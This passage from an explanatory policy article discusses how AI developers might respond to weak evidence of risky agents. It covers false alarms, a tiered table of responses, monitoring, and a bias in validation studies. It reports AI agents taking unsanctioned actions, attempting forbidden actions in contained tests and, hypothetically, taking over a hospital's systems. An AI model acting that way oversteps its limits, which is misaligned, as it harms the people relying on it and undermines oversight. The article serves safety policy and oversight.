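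Besides revealing danger, warnings can make it easier for developers to coordinate a response. NPR quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, as saying that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers to slow down "more viable". A warning that had the same effect without an attack would be much better.

Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Fist and colleagues support preparing for the risks of automated AI research, but they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They worry that governments could regulate counterproductively or concentrate power in a few companies. At the hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst warned that China might not slow down if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let autonomous agents operate freely.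 Whichever view is right, a decision to act on a warning should take the effect on competitors into account.

False alarms can also make people ignore later ones. In the example, a test that worked exactly as described would still have about a 47% chance of giving five false alarms in a row. The test looks even less accurate when people act on its alarms successfully. If delays prevent half of the 16 true cases, only eight of the 114 alarms will precede a serious event. Developers should say beforehand how many false alarms they expect, or people may abandon a useful test after a few apparent failures. A test that nobody has validated may never raise an alarm, which could make people less careful.

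The precautionary argument is strong, but it supports precautions for all highly capable agents more clearly than it supports decisions based on an adaptability score. If the potential harm is large enough to justify acting on a weak signal, it may also justify acting without one. An unvalidated score is therefore best used to decide which of these agents need extra attention beyond the basic precautions applied to all of them.

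### Responses that suit weak evidence

IST found that in all of the summer's incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody monitored the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Testers could change these conditions without knowing whether adaptability predicts harm. They could keep filters on unless a test requires otherwise, monitor every run, and physically separate dangerous tests from the internet.

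Fist and colleagues offer useful criteria for going further. They recommend measures that target only activities that could lead to serious, irreversible harm, cost little if the risk turns out to be small, and do not penalise the more cautious developers. Restricting one permission for a month meets these criteria better than banning a model. A developer could match its response to the evidence in this way:

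| Evidence | Response | When to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptability score jumps, with no increase in unsanctioned actions | Repeat the test with new obstacles; check that monitoring works | The jump does not appear in the new test |
| Forbidden attempts also rise in contained tests | Limit access to the internet and passwords; require approval for irreversible actions; release to a small group first | An agreed number of logged runs passes below a set rate of attempts |
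| Near misses occur in actual use | Suspend the permission involved; have outsiders investigate | Investigators find the cause and tests show that the fix works |
| Serious harm occurs, or safeguards repeatedly fail | Stop using the model for the affected work; consider halting related training | Independent reviewers confirm that the new safeguards work |

On its own, the adaptability score triggers only the first response, which takes little effort and produces more evidence. Later responses require behaviour closer to harm. But the responses don't have to follow the order of the table. An agent that takes over a hospital's systems on its first day should trigger the last response whatever its score, and a developer may reasonably withhold a model if contained tests reveal a severe enough danger. OpenAI did this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

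Extra monitoring can also make a worthless score look valid. Suppose two agents each take 20 unsanctioned actions, and the developer reviews 80% of the higher-scoring agent's runs but only 20% of the other's. Reviewers will find about 16 actions by the first and four by the second, so the high score will seem to have predicted a fourfold difference. To avoid this, the developer can review the same random share of every agent's runs for the validation study and exclude anything found only through the extra monitoring.
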